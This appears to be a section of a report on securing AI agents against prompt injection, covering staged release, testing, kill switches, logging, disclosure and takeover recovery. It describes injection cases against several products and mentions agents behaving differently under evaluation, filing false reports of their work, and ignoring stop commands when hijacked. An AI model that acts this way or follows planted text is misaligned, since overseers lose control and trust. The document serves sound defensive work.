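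Lockdown Mode targets the last step of a data theft, sending the data out. Injections can still reach the model, so a hostile file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Willison (2026) likes the setting because no AI system decides what to block. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes the agent and research features useful. OpenAI says the mode isn't for everyone and warns that some risk remains through any apps that are still connected. Company administrators can choose which apps stay available and which actions are allowed within them, so they could let an assistant read mail but not send it, if the app separates the two.

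OpenAI has not published how many attacks Lockdown Mode stops or how many tasks it keeps users from finishing. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Kodathala report both figures for the limits they tested, but they used simulated tasks. A company has to try a limit to find out how much it will hinder its own staff.

Zenity observed that companies loosen hard limits under competitive pressure, which also fits Atlas, whose replacement no longer bans downloads. The pressure is weaker when a limit affects something users rarely do. A list of permitted recipients would hardly bother someone who writes to the same thirty people every week, but a salesperson who contacts strangers all day would probably switch it off.

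## Launching, watching and repairing an agent

The limits on an agent usually change after launch, as owners connect new tools and drop rules that get in the way. Researchers also find flaws that nobody knew about. An operator therefore needs to decide when to widen the agent's access, how to notice an attack and what to do after one.

### Safe defaults and staged release

Defaults matter because many people never change them. OpenClaw did not require a login for its first two months. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise setting up agents to stop and ask a person when they are unsure. If one part fails, the rest should keep working with fewer functions. For example, if the program that scans incoming mail crashes, an email assistant could go on sorting old messages but lose the ability to send anything.

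A developer can release an agent to a small group of users first, as Anthropic did when it offered its browser extension to 1,000 subscribers. This limits how many people an early flaw can hurt, but it doesn't keep attackers out, since anyone can email one of those subscribers.

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's permissions in stages. An email assistant might start by summarising messages, then write drafts, then send mail to known contacts. The operator expands its access only if the results justify it, and withdraws access after failures. The agencies give no figures on how much harm this prevents, but it does keep the agent's access most limited when the operator knows least about it.

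### Testing before and after launch

The agencies want operators to attack the agent in a sandbox before launch and to keep running penetration tests afterwards. They acknowledge that a single round of testing proves little, because an agent may behave differently during an evaluation and small changes in wording can change the result. They write that these problems can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

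Tests also go out of date when the owner changes the agent. If someone adds a payment tool, an injection that previously could only spoil a summary can now cost money. In June, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

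### Switching off a tool

Monitoring is only useful if someone can act on it quickly. The agencies recommend software that automatically cuts an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. An off switch for each tool is probably more useful than one for the whole agent, because a company will hesitate to shut down its support desk but may not mind losing outgoing email for an hour.

The switch has to work outside the model, since a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop. It also has to take effect immediately. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who compromises a scheduling add-on can use account functions that should need a new check each time. Withdrawing a permission from such an agent might have no effect until it restarts.

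### Logs that explain what happened

David C suggests keeping enough records to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He also points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. For example, if an assistant that has never opened the payroll folder tries to open it three times in one morning, that is worth investigating even if every attempt fails.

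The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends logging changes to the agent's memory, identity and permissions. It recommends storing logs where the agent can't alter them, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. Operators should also compare the agent's own reports with separate system logs, which would have exposed the false reports in *Agents of Chaos*. But agents produce long, repetitive records, so the important line can be hard to find. The list of evidence that Pustozerova and colleagues propose for incident reports is a reasonable guide to what to keep.

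A company that buys an agent shouldn't assume the vendor keeps these records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, makes developers responsible for defending the model against injection. It assigns sandboxing, least privilege and, where appropriate, audit logs to whoever deploys the agent.

### From private report to installed fix

A flaw that an outside researcher finds usually goes through five stages:

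1. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor's staff triage the report, which means that they check whether it is real, how serious it is and whether to fix it.
3. Developers write and test a patch.
4. The vendor or the researcher publishes a description, often with a catalogue number so that owners can check whether they are affected.
5. Owners install the patched version. With a cloud service, the vendor can often make the change for everyone.

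In several of the cases above, the vendor closed the report at triage. Google closed Mindgard's report on Antigravity as "intended behavior", Anthropic closed Manifold's as something it was already tracking, and Amazon closed Zenity's first one as "informative". A researcher who disagrees can do little except object and then publish the findings, which Mindgard did six days after reporting them.

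Owners and attackers learn about a flaw at the same time, when it is published. The owner then has to see the notice, check that the new version doesn't break anything and install it on every machine before an attacker sends one working request. Attackers tried to exploit Langflow's flaw within about 20 hours of the advisory. ASD's ACSC (2026), the cyber security centre within the Australian Signals Directorate, warned in May that attackers' use of AI is shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it.

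Keeping quiet about a flaw is a poor alternative to publishing it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of open-source software to see what changed, while owners who haven't heard of the flaw have no reason to update quickly. The usual compromise is to publish once a patch is available, but this fails when the vendor takes months to release one or decides not to fix the problem.

### Who pays for prompt injection findings

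Many vendors pay "bounties" to people who report flaws, but not all of them count prompt injection as a flaw. Google treated most planted-text attacks on Antigravity as known issues, though it invited reports of commands that ran even when automatic running was turned off. It doubted that Mindgard's finding deserved a reward, but it paid for the report of the exposed login token, an ordinary software fault. OpenClaw's maintainers reject reports of strangers misusing an agent's tools if the owner let those strangers talk to the agent.

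AI companies have been more willing to pay for prompt injections in competitions than through standing offers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, helped sponsor Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Unlike a standing offer, which has no natural limit, a contest has a budget set in advance.

A comparison by Willison (2025) helps explain the reluctance. A developer who learns of a SQL injection flaw can correct the mistake and be fully protected again. Training a model against a reported prompt injection may not stop a reworded version, so a company that paid for every wording might have to keep paying indefinitely.

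Researchers who get neither a fix nor a reward have more reason to publish early. A sensible compromise would be to pay them when an injection gets past a limit that ordinary software should have enforced, such as a ban on writing outside the project folder, because developers can properly fix that kind of fault. Google's invitation for Antigravity came close to this.

### After a suspected takeover

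The usual response to a break-in is to isolate the affected machines, study the logs, install the patch and restore everything from a backup. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample plans for attacks on AI, including one for detecting prompt injection. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook*, a consultant's account of that framework, explains that the usual response falls short because someone who tricks an agent may never break into anything, and so may leave none of the traces that security software looks for.

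The operator should disconnect the agent first, along with its scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started. Disconnecting is better than deleting, because the memory and logs may be the only evidence of what the attacker did.

The operator next has to cancel the agent's credentials at the services that issued them, since deleting a key from the agent's machine doesn't disable copies of it. Zenity's researchers could use an AgentCore agent's stolen credentials from an outside computer. It is safest to replace every key the agent could read, even those it doesn't seem to have used, and to sign it out of any open sessions. This is much faster with a list made in advance. A talk at NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, summarised in NIST (2026), recommended an inventory of models, data stores and the tools each agent uses.

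The operator then looks for anything the attacker left behind. The agent's memory and instruction files may contain planted orders, and its settings may make it start an unfamiliar program. The operator also checks add-ons and the memory of any other agent that this one could change. In Mindgard's demonstration, the harmful settings file remained after the user uninstalled Antigravity, so reinstalling the program is not enough.

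Finally, the operator rebuilds the agent from a clean copy. The latest backup may still contain the planted note, so the copy has to date from before the hostile text arrived, and the operator needs good logs to find out when that was. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping earlier versions for this purpose. The rebuilt agent gets new credentials, preferably with narrower permissions. Someone also has to check the emails, payments and code changes the old agent made, because rebuilding doesn't undo them.

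A patch fixes the vulnerability the attacker used, but a stolen key still works, and the agent can keep following instructions the attacker left in its memory. The operator may then believe the problem is over while the attacker still has access. If the attack began with prompt injection, there may be no reliable patch.

### Where the official guidance agrees and differs

In a December 2025 article for the British National Cyber Security Centre, David C tells developers to plan as if an attacker could use the agent's tools directly, because no fix may ever eliminate prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be suitable for a language model. He warns that developers who build AI into their applications without planning for prompt injection may repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend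 on databases without protecting them, and it took years of breaches before safer defaults spread.

A day later, OWASP (2025) published a list of ten risks to agents, which is still the current edition. The list is meant as a starting point for people building or defending agents.

NIST's work is less finished. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, and NIST later summarised the replies. Most commenters agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. On 9 November NIST released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), its catalogue of attacks and defences. The draft adds an index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

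Recovery is the largest gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists updating the agency's general guide to cyber incidents as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are mainly for agents that exceed their instructions on their own. A footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection as "instructed", so hijackings are not the practices' main focus. Several of the practices would still help with hijackings, such as rehearsing the response and checking the containment before restarting an agent.

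The British and joint guidance both recommend least privilege, monitoring, and assuming that some attacks will succeed. They differ on filters. David C is wary of blocking text that resembles known attacks, because there are endless ways to reword one, and he distrusts any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including David C's own agency, recommend injection filters as a partial measure. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks, whereas he puts more weight on safeguards that don't involve a language model.

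Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks support David C's position on determined attackers, but filters still catch copied attacks, so both positions can be right. An operator can install a filter but shouldn't give the agent more access because of it.

These sources also rely on different kinds of evidence. David C links to research, including *The Attacker Moves Second* and the CaMeL paper. The joint guidance illustrates risks with invented scenarios and reports no attack rates. OWASP and NIST's summaries rely largely on expert opinion. Much of the advice on staging, logging and recovery is good security practice carried over from older systems, with little measurement of how well it works for agents.

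### A schedule for the operator

The agencies mostly don't say when to take the steps they recommend, so the schedule below puts them in order, counting from the agent's launch. Nearly all of the steps come from the joint guidance. The advice on failed tool calls is David C's, and the American practices also include the repeated drills.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Choose a low-risk task. Give the agent its own identity, minimal permissions and credentials that expire. Approve a list of tools and versions. Attack the agent in a sandbox. Store logs where it can't change them. Rehearse the response to a takeover, including the return to an earlier version. |
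| First hour | Check that the logs record prompts, tool calls and changes to memory. Make sure that only registered agents and keys are active. Watch for failed tool calls, with someone ready to interrupt the agent. |
| First day | Compare the agent's reports with the system logs. Review every action that a safeguard blocked or a person refused. Look for unexpected changes in permissions. |
| First week | Fix the problems that the logs reveal. Decide from the results whether to widen the agent's access, leave it alone or reduce it. |
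| Each month | Repeat the attack tests, with any new tools included. Remove permissions the agent no longer needs. Check that add-ons are up to date and still on the approved list. Review new threats and repeat the takeover drill. |
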